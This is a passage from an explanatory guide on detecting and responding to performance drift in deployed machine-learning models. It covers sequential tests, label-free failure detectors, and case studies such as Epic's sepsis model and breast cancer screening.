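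The chart depends heavily on the baseline. If the company estimated the 90% from 400 replies, the standard error is 1.5 points, so the true figure could easily be 88.5%. The chart would then raise an alarm about every 27 weeks even though nothing had changed since release. A large acceptance test therefore also makes later monitoring more reliable.

Dolin and colleagues cite a study that used CUSUM charts to track changes in the inputs to medical AI. Like other methods that compare inputs, these charts can raise an alarm over a harmless change.

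### Tests that are valid at any stopping time

A CUSUM chart will give a false alarm if it runs for long enough. Other sequential tests keep the chance of ever giving one below 5%, however often the company checks the results and whenever it stops testing.

One such test works like a series of bets. The company starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each reply:

multiplier = (chance of this result if 20% of replies are bad) / (chance of this result if 10% are bad)

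A bad reply doubles the score, and a good one multiplies it by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. If no more than 10% of replies are bad, the score doesn't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If 20% of replies are bad, the score reaches 20 after about 75 replies on average.

The guarantee makes the test less sensitive. If 14% of replies are bad, the score tends to shrink, and the test may never detect that the model is worse than 10%. A late change also takes longer to detect. After 500 replies at the normal 10%, the score is typically so low that detecting a jump to 20% would take about 480 more replies. To reduce these problems, the company can average several tests that assume different failure rates, and start a new one each month with its own share of the 5%.

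*When Your Model Stops Working* uses a related method to monitor calibration, which is how well a model's stated probabilities match what happens. The method's limit on false alarms holds however long monitoring continues, with no assumption about how the data are distributed before or after a change.

Tests can also run only at scheduled reviews. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) analyses a test that is run every s cases on the latest w cases. If each review has enough data, the test almost always detects a large enough change within w + s − 2 cases. This limit is 498 cases for a test run every 100 cases on the latest 400.

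*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* tracks a model's average error since monitoring began, which can be slow to reflect a recent change. If the error rate is 5% for a year and then jumps to 15%, the average would take another 22 weeks to pass 8%. A user who cares about current performance therefore needs to average over a recent period only, or restart the monitoring.

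*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes a test for credit models that isn't triggered by a general rise in defaults. In a recession, more borrowers default, even if the model still separates risky loans from safe ones. The test therefore takes each month's number of defaults as given and checks only whether the loans that defaulted were the ones the model had rated as riskier.

### Allowing for a tolerated drop

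Few users would withdraw a model because its accuracy had fallen by half a percentage point. Dolin and colleagues therefore build a tolerated drop, τ, into the test:

H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

M₀ is the model's performance before release and M₁ is its performance now. The null hypothesis, H₀, is that performance has not dropped by more than a tolerable amount. The user rejects H₀ only if the evidence for a larger drop is strong enough. Another test compares M₁ with a fixed minimum, and its H₀ is that M₁ meets that minimum.

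Suppose the company's model got 90% of 400 emails right before release and 84% of 400 fresh ones now, and that the company tolerates a drop of 3 points. The observed drop is 6 points, with a standard error of 2.4, so it exceeds the tolerance by 1.3 standard errors. The p-value is about 10%, which is not significant at the 5% level. A test against a fixed minimum of 87% gives a p-value of about 4%, which is significant. That minimum equals the old score minus the tolerance, but the first test also allows for the uncertainty in the old score.

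A non-significant result doesn't show that the drop is tolerable. In this example, the best estimate of the drop is twice the tolerated amount. If the company needs evidence that the model is still good enough, it should reverse the hypotheses and assume that the model has become unacceptable until the data show otherwise. This takes more labels, and an inconclusive result then means that the company continues to treat the model as unacceptable.

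Dolin and colleagues propose testing first whether the data have changed, then whether performance has dropped too far, and finally which subgroups are affected. They assume that cases within each period are independent and do not cover language models. Anyone following this order should include labels in the first test, because comparing inputs alone can miss concept shift.

### Confidence as an estimate of accuracy

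Reference answers may arrive months after the predictions. Dolin and colleagues mention hospitals that use readmission within 30 days as a stand-in for outcomes at 90 days. These substitutes are available sooner, but their link to the real outcome can weaken over time.

Another option is to estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence. If a classifier's probabilities are accurate, an answer that it gives with 80% confidence is right 80% of the time, so:

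estimated accuracy = average confidence in the chosen answers

This works only if the probabilities are accurate for each kind of input, not just on average. The camera model in the first section was 91.5% accurate where it was trained and 77.5% accurate at the depot, which took more of its images at night. If the model reported 91.5% confidence for every image, the estimate would be correct in the first setting and far too high at the depot. If its confidence instead matched its accuracy on each kind of image, 95% by day and 60% by night, the estimate would be correct in both.

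Concept shift defeats even a perfectly calibrated model, because the model's confidence stays the same when the right answers change.

### The Suitability Filter

Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, combine several signs of confidence and add a statistical test. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on labelled cases from the original setting, and record 12 signals for each one, such as the top probability and its lead over the second.
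2. Train a simple second model to predict from these signals whether each answer is right.
3. Use the second model to estimate accuracy on a separate labelled test set and on unlabelled cases from the user.
4. Test whether the user's estimated accuracy is lower by more than a chosen margin.

The test starts from the assumption that the model is unsuitable. The result is either "suitable" or "inconclusive", so a model can't pass just because the sample was too small to be informative.

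Pouget and colleagues tested the filter on satellite images of buildings and land, with a margin of zero. The filter never classified the model as suitable in the roughly 8,400 experiments where accuracy was more than 3 points lower on the user's images than on the test set. When accuracy was more than 3 points higher, it classified the model as suitable in over 80% of cases. It made more mistakes when the difference was smaller. The nearly 29,000 experiments reused 46 overlapping groups of images and three versions of one model, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent experiments would.

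The filter's limit on wrong passes holds only if the second model's estimates are accurate for the user's data, which nobody can check without labels. Pouget and colleagues suggest labelling a small sample and correcting the margin:

corrected margin = margin + (error of the estimate on test data) − (error of the estimate on the user's data)

Suppose the filter estimates 88% accuracy on the test set, where true accuracy is 90%, and 86% on the user's sample, where true accuracy is 82%. Subtracting these errors of 2 and 4 points from a margin of 3 points gives a corrected margin of 3 − 2 − 4 = −3, so the user's estimated accuracy must be at least 3 points higher than the test set estimate. The main experiments did not use this correction.

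The method handles covariate shift. Pouget and colleagues state that it doesn't address other kinds of shift, such as label shift, and it can't detect a change in the right answers.

### Disagreement between versions of a model

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement between models to detect failures. Their method, D3M, relies on underspecification, which means that different models can fit the training data equally well. These models should mostly agree on familiar inputs and disagree more on inputs where the original model is likely to fail.

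During training, the last layer of the model learns a range of plausible outputs for each input. The developer then takes many random batches of held-out inputs. For each batch, the software draws several alternative sets of answers and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model's usual answers. After release, the software does the same for each new batch and raises an alarm if this rate is higher than in, say, 90% of the held-out batches. This step needs no labels or training data.

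The researchers tested it on three datasets where the model was known to do worse, with a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. The table gives the share of batches on which it raised an alarm:

| Data | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Newly collected small photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 89% | 93% | 99% |

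The heart disease results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for batches of 50. An older method, Detectron, detected 82% of those batches, but it needs the training data and has to retrain a model for each check.

The researchers trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days. Its accuracy barely fell on records from later half-years, and D3M gave few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, accuracy fell sharply and D3M detected the drop.

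D3M fails when the alternative answers share the model's mistake. They all rely on the same internal features, so if one feature becomes misleading, they can all be confidently wrong in the same way. Like the other two methods, D3M also can't detect when the right answer for familiar inputs changes. A buyer can't add it to a closed model, because the developer has to build the special last layer. With a 10% false-alarm rate per batch, weekly use would almost certainly produce at least one false alarm within a year.

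*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) also describes an alarm that needs no labels, for models that keep adjusting themselves to new inputs. The alarm is designed to sound when performance drops by more than a tolerated amount, with a limit on false alarms over time. Such alarms can help a user decide when to label a fresh sample early, but regular sampling still has to continue because no alarm will sound for concept shift.

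### The case for local tests at every hospital

Hospitals have usually relied on external validation, in which researchers test a model on data from outside the place where it was developed. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that this is the wrong standard.

Researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the hospitals that will use the model. A test at one or two outside hospitals is therefore weak evidence of how the model will perform at a third, or at the same hospitals two years later. Some models also use inputs that reflect how a hospital works, such as the timing of test orders. Youssef and colleagues doubt that a model for predicting readmissions should work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, where patients and care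 differ. Whether a prediction helps a patient also depends on what local staff do with it.

One proposal is for each hospital to test a model on its own past records, run it without showing clinicians its predictions, tune it on the data collected and then keep testing it. The argument is strongest for models that vendors tune to each site, because the hospitals then no longer use the same model. The Epic sepsis model is now tuned this way.

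### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic health records, released a model in 2018 that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, they excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76–0.83. At the alert level tested, the model flagged 33% of patients with sepsis, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

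Part of the gap between Epic's results and the University of Michigan's came from how cases were labelled. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis using billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise.

Later tests of the first version gave very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's models generally did worse in outside tests than in Epic's own, with widely varying results. TechTarget reports that the review covered 22 studies at 34 sites and that the sepsis model's average AUC was 0.65.

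Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train or tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Each system had tuned the model to its own patients. To compare them, the researchers chose the cut-off at each site that gave 60% sensitivity:

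| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off for 60% sensitivity (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site. But a hospital that used Emory's cut-off could get a very different sensitivity than Emory did, so it would have to set its own cut-off.

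On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and left out patients who had sepsis by then. Counting those patients as missed lowers the model's sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to 42%.

A model already in use can also affect the labels it is tested against. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to place those orders, which would make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small. The hospitals had also used alerts from the old version.

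Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, avoided this problem by running its locally trained version silently. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) scored the same predictions for 198,494 visits against three common definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on the definition. A hospital that changed its definition between two rounds of testing could therefore mistake the resulting change in AUC for drift. Dutta and colleagues kept the definitions constant, checked the AUC every week for five and a half months, and detected no drift.

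The AUC can also change with the mix of patients. Under the definition used in training, it was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. In about two thirds of all visits, the patient went home from that department. Few of those patients had sepsis, so they were easy to rank below the others. If a hospital began to treat more people with minor problems, its AUC could rise even if the model had not improved. *Which Loans, Not How Many* cites research showing that measures of this kind depend on the mix of cases.

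### Cost, small hospitals and shared evidence

These results support Youssef and colleagues' call for local tests, but small hospitals may not have enough patients for them. Mass General Brigham's two smallest hospitals together had 102 sepsis cases in the five and a half months, or about nine a month each. Under the strictest of the three definitions, they had 19. If a model catches five of a month's nine cases, the exact 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 21% to 86%. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 60% takes about 80 cases before the change and 80 after, and one of these hospitals would need nearly nine months to collect each set.

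Local testing also needs people who can extract records, define the outcome and analyse the results. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without testing them internally. If a rule left all testing to individual hospitals, many of them might therefore not test at all.

Evidence from several sites can help a hospital before it has any data of its own, and can reveal patterns that no single hospital could see. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study in which the first version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A cancer centre could use that result to decide against buying the model, or to plan a larger local test. In the four-site study of the second version, the two sites made up only of specialist referral centres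 had the lowest AUCs, which suggests a similar pattern. Four sites are too few to separate the possible reasons.

Some models also do well in outside tests. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke Health, on 205,005 visits to the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. The model's AUC was 0.906–0.960.

Local tests should supplement tests at many sites, not replace them. Hospitals need local tests to set cut-offs and notice changes, while tests at many sites help them choose a model and interpret a small local sample. Hospitals with few cases could pool results with similar hospitals if they all use the same model version and definitions. They can still retest the model often on a fixed set of cases, because that requires no new patients.

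### The state of monitoring in 2026

Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release.

NIST's *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) covers monitoring across all industries and draws on three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It concludes that people across the field agree on the need for monitoring, but that best practices and validated methods are still at an early stage. It collects experts' views and doesn't measure how common each problem is.

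The problems with checking whether a system still works as intended were mostly about method. Participants lacked good reference answers, and asked how to set a baseline and how large a deviation should trigger a review. Some effects appear only after long tracking. Logs may be scattered across many machines, and privacy rules or a vendor's secrecy can keep them from the people who need them. One participant pointed out that people tend to ignore automatic surveys unless they are unhappy.

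Participants also named the cost of monitoring and the difficulty of hiring qualified staff. Some said that companies have little reason to report incidents, or to pay for monitoring unless customers ask for it. Outside evaluations often happen only once.

The report lists the schedule for retesting as an open question, including whether dates or events should determine it. One participant asked, "How often should we be re-evaluating?" Others didn't know who should do the monitoring, or what an organisation should do after detecting an anomaly.

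## Finding the cause of a failed test and deciding what to do

A failed test doesn't show what needs repairing. Going back to the previous software version will help if the water company's accuracy falls in January because of a bad update, but not if it falls because customers are writing about frozen pipes.

### Reading three signals together

The company can combine its score on the fixed set, its score on a fresh sample, and a comparison of current emails with earlier ones. The comparison should use emails as customers send them, before the company's software processes them.

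| Fixed set | Fresh sample | Inputs | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Same | A fault in the served system | Run the fixed set on the last trusted version, and compare settings and stored inputs |
| Holds | Falls | Different | A new mix of cases | Compare accuracy slice by slice |
| Holds | Falls | Same | Concept shift or a change in labelling | Relabel some old cases |
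| Holds | Falls by less than the margin of error | Same | Chance | Label another fresh sample, of a size fixed in advance |
| Falls | Holds | Same or different | Outdated reference answers, or a fault in cases that are now rare | Read the cases that went from right to wrong |
| Holds | Holds | Different | A harmless shift | Check the slices that have grown |

Concept shift and a change in labelling produce the same pattern, because both change the answers but not the emails. To tell them apart, the company can mix 100 old emails with the new ones and have duty officers label them all without seeing the earlier labels. Suppose the officers now call 15 of the old "ordinary" emails urgent. If managers have changed the rule, this is concept shift and the model has to follow the new rule. If nobody changed the rule and a new officer is just stricter, the new labels are wrong, and retraining on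 them would train the model to repeat the officer's mistakes. If the officers give the old emails the same labels as before, the company should look again for a change in the emails that its comparison missed.

A broken data source can look like a new mix of cases. A hospital's fixed set may store each patient's blood results, so a failed link to the laboratory would corrupt live records but not the stored ones. Two causes can also occur together, so all three checks are worth rerunning after each repair.

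### Splitting the drop between mix and slices

Suppose 80% of the company's autumn emails are about accounts and 20% are about the water supply. The model sorts 95% of account emails and 75% of supply emails correctly, so its overall accuracy is 91%. In January, half of the emails are about the supply, and accuracy on those falls to 65%. Accuracy on account emails is still 95%, but overall accuracy is now 80%.

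The company can split the 11-point drop into two parts:

change from mix = sum over slices of (new share − old share) × old accuracy

change within slices = sum over slices of new share × (new accuracy − old accuracy)

Supply emails grew from 20% to 50% of the cases, which lowered overall accuracy by 6 points ((0.5 − 0.8) × 95% + (0.5 − 0.2) × 75%). Accuracy on supply emails also fell from 75% to 65%, which lowered overall accuracy by another 5 points (0.5 × (65% − 75%)). A repair that brought supply emails back to 75% would raise overall accuracy from 80% to only 85%, compared with 91% originally.

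These figures depend on the order of the calculation. If the company applied the change in mix to the new accuracies instead of the old ones, it would attribute 9 points to mix and 2 to the slice. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) links such splits to the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which economists have used since the 1970s to explain disparities between groups.

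Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the two settings on a shared mix instead, which gives the most weight to cases that are common in both. Each slice's weight is proportional to:

old share × new share / (old share + new share)

For the company, the shared mix is 68% account emails and 32% supply emails. The change from the autumn mix to the shared mix accounts for 2.3 points of the drop in overall accuracy, the lower accuracy on supply emails for 3.2, and the change from the shared mix to January's for 5.5. Cai and colleagues suggest treating the two mix figures as similar in kind, since the boundary between them is partly arbitrary.

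The split helps a developer choose a remedy. If difficult but familiar cases have become more common, reweighting the old training data to match the new mix may be enough. If the difficult cases were rare or absent in training, someone has to collect and label more of them. A large change within slices may require new labels or an extra input that explains why the answers differ.

Broad slices can hide a further change in the mix of cases. Suppose half of January's supply emails are about frozen pipes, and the model gets 55% of those and 75% of the rest right. Its accuracy on supply emails is then 65%, down from 75% in the autumn sample, which had no emails about frozen pipes. Accuracy has fallen without the model getting worse at any kind of email. Small slices also produce noisy figures. With 100 labelled supply emails from each period, the 10-point fall has a standard error of 6.4 points,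 so it could be due to chance.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, search for groups with a large drop in performance and then test which inputs could explain it. They took a readmission-prediction model from an academic hospital and applied it at a safety-net hospital, which treats many patients who can't pay. Accuracy fell by 6.1% overall, but by 15.4% in a group that made up 41.8% of the new hospital's patients. The number of emergency visits came up as an explanation both for the effect of the change in patient mix and for a change in how inputs related to outcomes. When one input explains both, its definition may have changed, and they found that the two hospitals did extract it differently. After they corrected this, the change in patient mix no longer caused a significant drop in any group.

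### Replaying a fault on labelled cases

Leest and colleagues developed counterfactual model testing to estimate, before current labels arrive, how much a known data fault matters. In their music service, for example, recorded listening could fall because users are listening less or because matches with users' records failed.

The usual way to estimate current performance is to reweight old labelled cases so that their inputs have the same distribution as the new ones. When users' behaviour really had changed, the estimated F1 score was within 0.01 of the true value on average. When half of the listening records were missing because they had failed to match, the average error was 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming that nothing had changed. Reweighting treated active users with missing records as if they were inactive users about to leave.

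The new method reproduces both kinds of change on old cases:

1. Take labelled cases from a period when the model performed acceptably.
2. Reproduce each known fault in them. If the age field is missing for 60% of current users, delete 60% of the old ages and fill the gaps with the same software.
3. Reweight the cases to match the current population, using only inputs that the faults don't affect.
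4. Run the model and score its answers.
5. Repeat the test with one fault left out. The difference in score is the estimated gain from repairing that fault.

In the music service's tests with missing data, estimates of accuracy were off by about 3 points on average, compared with about 5 points for reweighting alone and about 13 for assuming no change.

In a 12-week simulation with five faults, the size of a fault was a poor guide to its importance. In one week, a failed match with users' profiles affected many users, but repairing it would have helped little, and a wrong table of payment types mattered more. In another week, correcting out-of-date listening data would have lowered the F1 score.

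The method missed a sharp fall in week 8, when the share of users who left nearly doubled for reasons the researchers did not establish. It can't reproduce concept shift or a change in labelling. Somebody also has to identify each fault first. All the faults were simulated, so the method still needs testing on real incidents.

### When people act on the predictions

A correct warning can look like a false alarm if people act on it, as when the duty team repairs a leak before it damages a building. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with warnings that sepsis patients will develop dangerously low blood pressure, which quick treatment can prevent.

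Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 60 of them would deteriorate, along with 20 of the other 900. Doctors treat everyone the model flags and prevent half of the 60 cases. The records then show 30 deteriorations among flagged patients and 20 among the rest. The model's positive predictive value appears to be 30% instead of the true 60%, and its sensitivity appears to be 60% (30 of 50) instead of the true 75% (60 of 80). A more effective treatment would lower both measured figures further.

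In a simulation in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026), the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points. The model hadn't changed, but its apparent sensitivity was then about 40% too low and its apparent positive predictive value about 65% too low.

A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that denies a form of life support to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. A model gives one group of patients a 9% chance of survival, so they don't get the treatment and they die. A model retrained on those records would predict 0% for similar patients, even if better treatment could now save some of them.

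A silent trial before release avoids both problems, because nobody acts on the outputs. Afterwards, a hospital could withhold alerts for a random share of patients and test the model on them. This gives unbiased results, but may be unethical once doctors rely on the alerts. The other remedies are only partial:

- **Use only untreated patients.** Doctors tend to treat those at highest risk, so the remaining patients aren't representative. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, explain that reweighting can't fix this if the hospital treats everyone above a cut-off, because no untreated high-risk patients remain.
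- **Check calibration among untreated patients.** The hospital checks whether about 20% of untreated patients with a 20% predicted risk deteriorate. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that this can detect a decline even when overall accuracy is biased. Treatment decisions must depend only on the score and other recorded facts, or any bias from unrecorded facts must stay constant. The method works less well as doctors come to trust the model and leave fewer high-risk patients untreated.
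- **Compare patients just above and just below the cut-off.** Their risks are similar but only one group gets an alert, so a difference in outcomes estimates the alert's effect. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends this design to models that change over time. It measures the effect of being flagged, whether or not doctors then treat the patient.
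- **Add back the prevented cases.** If a separate study shows how well the treatment works, the hospital can correct the result:

true positive predictive value = observed value + (share of all patients whose deterioration the alerts prevented) / (share of patients flagged)

In the example, this is 30% + 3%/10% = 60%. The 3% is only as reliable as the separate study, and nobody can fully check whether that study allowed for every difference between treated and untreated patients.

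An organisation can also test whether predictions affect outcomes at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose giving people "yes" or "no" predictions at random and comparing what happens to them. The approximate minimum number of people in each group is:

n = 3.84 × (s − s²/2) / d²

Here s is the sum of the two groups' outcome rates and d is the difference between them. Detecting a difference between 60% and 30% takes about 21 people per group, while detecting one between 5% and 4% takes about 3,300. With groups of these sizes, the test would detect the difference only about half the time. Random predictions might be acceptable for choosing which customers receive an offer, but not for deciding who gets life support.

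### Choosing a response

| Response | When it fits | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back | A recent change caused the fault, and the old version still works | The fixed set through the live route, then a fresh sample |
| Narrow the permitted use | One slice fails, and software can recognise it | The routing rule, and the pass mark on the cases that remain |
| Adjust the threshold | The model still ranks cases well but flags too many or too few | Sensitivity and specificity on cases not used to choose the new threshold |
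| Recalibrate | The ranking is sound but the probabilities are wrong | Calibration on later cases, and any threshold that uses the probabilities |
| Retrain on local data | The right answers or the kinds of case have changed, and there are enough reliable labels | The whole acceptance test, including slices that passed before |
| Withdraw | No safe repair is ready | Whatever replaces the model, then the whole acceptance test before it returns |

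The water company could narrow the model's permitted use by sending emails about frozen pipes to a person instead. It can't retrain a vendor's closed model, but it can revise and retest the prompt.

A threshold can go out of date even when the model still ranks cases well. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system silently at 12 sites in London in 2023, with a threshold they had set using data from 2016. The AUC was 0.98, as in their earlier test, but the system would have recalled 11.3% of women for further tests at one screening service and 12.3% at the other. The first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.

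After about two weeks, the researchers raised the threshold, and the system's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The two periods covered different women, so the new threshold may not explain the whole fall. Screening found only 73 cancers during the trial, too few to estimate how many more cancers the system would miss at the higher threshold.

**Recalibration.** A model can rank patients well and still give misleading probabilities. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* describes a thyroid cancer model with an AUC of nearly 0.90 on patients from outside its development data. Only about 61 events occurred for every 100 that it predicted. A common correction is:

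log-odds of new probability = a + b × log-odds of old probability

*Learning from drops* recommends adjusting only a when the overall level of risk is wrong, and both a and b when the predictions are also too extreme or too cautious. With a = −0.5 and b = 0.5, a 90% prediction becomes 65% and a 10% prediction becomes 17%. The ranking of patients stays the same, but a 50% threshold would flag only those whose old prediction was above 73%.

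A hospital can do this without access to the model's internals. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* suggests using 6 to 12 months of local admissions and checking the result every quarter. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* cites a six-year study of a model that predicts kidney injury. Retraining it once and recalibrating it twice, when monitoring suggested a need, gave better calibration than leaving it unchanged or retraining it every year.

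**Retraining** the model is the most extensive change, and it can make the model worse if the new data are corrupt. *High Time for Pathology AI* treats retraining as an option after an investigation has found the cause, not as an automatic response to every shift.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tests a cautious policy that retrains only if it detects drift, has enough labels and measures a real decline. Otherwise it alerts a person, and it rolls back new versions that do badly in a trial release. No policy was best on all 13 data streams. Policies that retrained often did best when retraining cost little. When retraining cost more, the cautious policy beat three simpler ones, but only on four streams and within limited ranges of cost. It also lost to frequent retraining on the stream designed to test corrupted data. The scores counted every wrong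 prediction equally, so they are a poor guide where one kind of error is far more dangerous than another.

The response to a failed test also depends on what the hospital is permitted to change. Awais and Rehman (2026), in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, expect hospitals to test models locally. They think changing thresholds is permissible for some products, but that retraining will almost always need the vendor's involvement and a regulator's review. They also want hospitals to name in advance who can pause a model. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends suspending a system when required inputs are unavailable or performance falls outside preset limits.

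### A better average that hid a loss

*Persistent Cross-Institutional Domain Shift in Narrow-Band Imaging Classification of Colorectal Lesions* (Nomiya, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) compares models from hospitals in Sendai and Hirosaki, Japan. The models classify small patches of bowel images as background, one of two grades of dysplasia (abnormal cells that may become cancer), or one of two stages of invasive cancer. The researchers first tested the Sendai models on Hirosaki images. They then trained new models on the Hirosaki images, keeping all patches from the same lesion together whenever they split the data.

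Accuracy rose from 71.1% to 77.0%, but the share of patches that the models classified correctly fell in two of the five classes:

| Class | Hirosaki lesions | Sendai models | Hirosaki models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Not applicable | 89.6% | 95.7% |
| Low-grade dysplasia | 257 | 20.4% | 65.4% |
| High-grade dysplasia | 126 | 67.5% | 41.7% |
| Superficially invasive cancer | 11 | 3.6% | 17.5% |
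| Deeply invasive cancer | 8 | 30.1% | 16.0% |

Gains in three classes raised overall accuracy by about 10 points, and losses in high-grade dysplasia and deeply invasive cancer lowered it by about 4. Balanced accuracy also rose, from 42.2% to 47.3%. A hospital could therefore have approved the new models on either measure even though they missed more of the most advanced cancers.

The results for invasive cancer are uncertain because the thousands of patches of deeply invasive cancer came from only eight lesions, and each new model trained on about five of those. The researchers did not measure how often the models would misdiagnose a whole lesion or a patient. They trained the Hirosaki models from a general image model, so the study doesn't show whether training the Sendai models further would have preserved their strengths.

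Changing a model only where it fails may limit such losses. Singh and colleagues tried this with a model that predicts who has public health insurance, trained on data from Nebraska and applied to Louisiana. Retraining it for everyone raised the AUC from 0.69 to 0.73, while updating it only for the affected group raised the AUC to 0.75. In the group that full retraining harmed most, the AUC was 0.42 after full retraining and 0.66 after the targeted update, though the margins of error were wide and overlapped. At Hirosaki, a targeted update for deeply invasive cancer would need more lesions, probably from other hospitals, to train and test the model.
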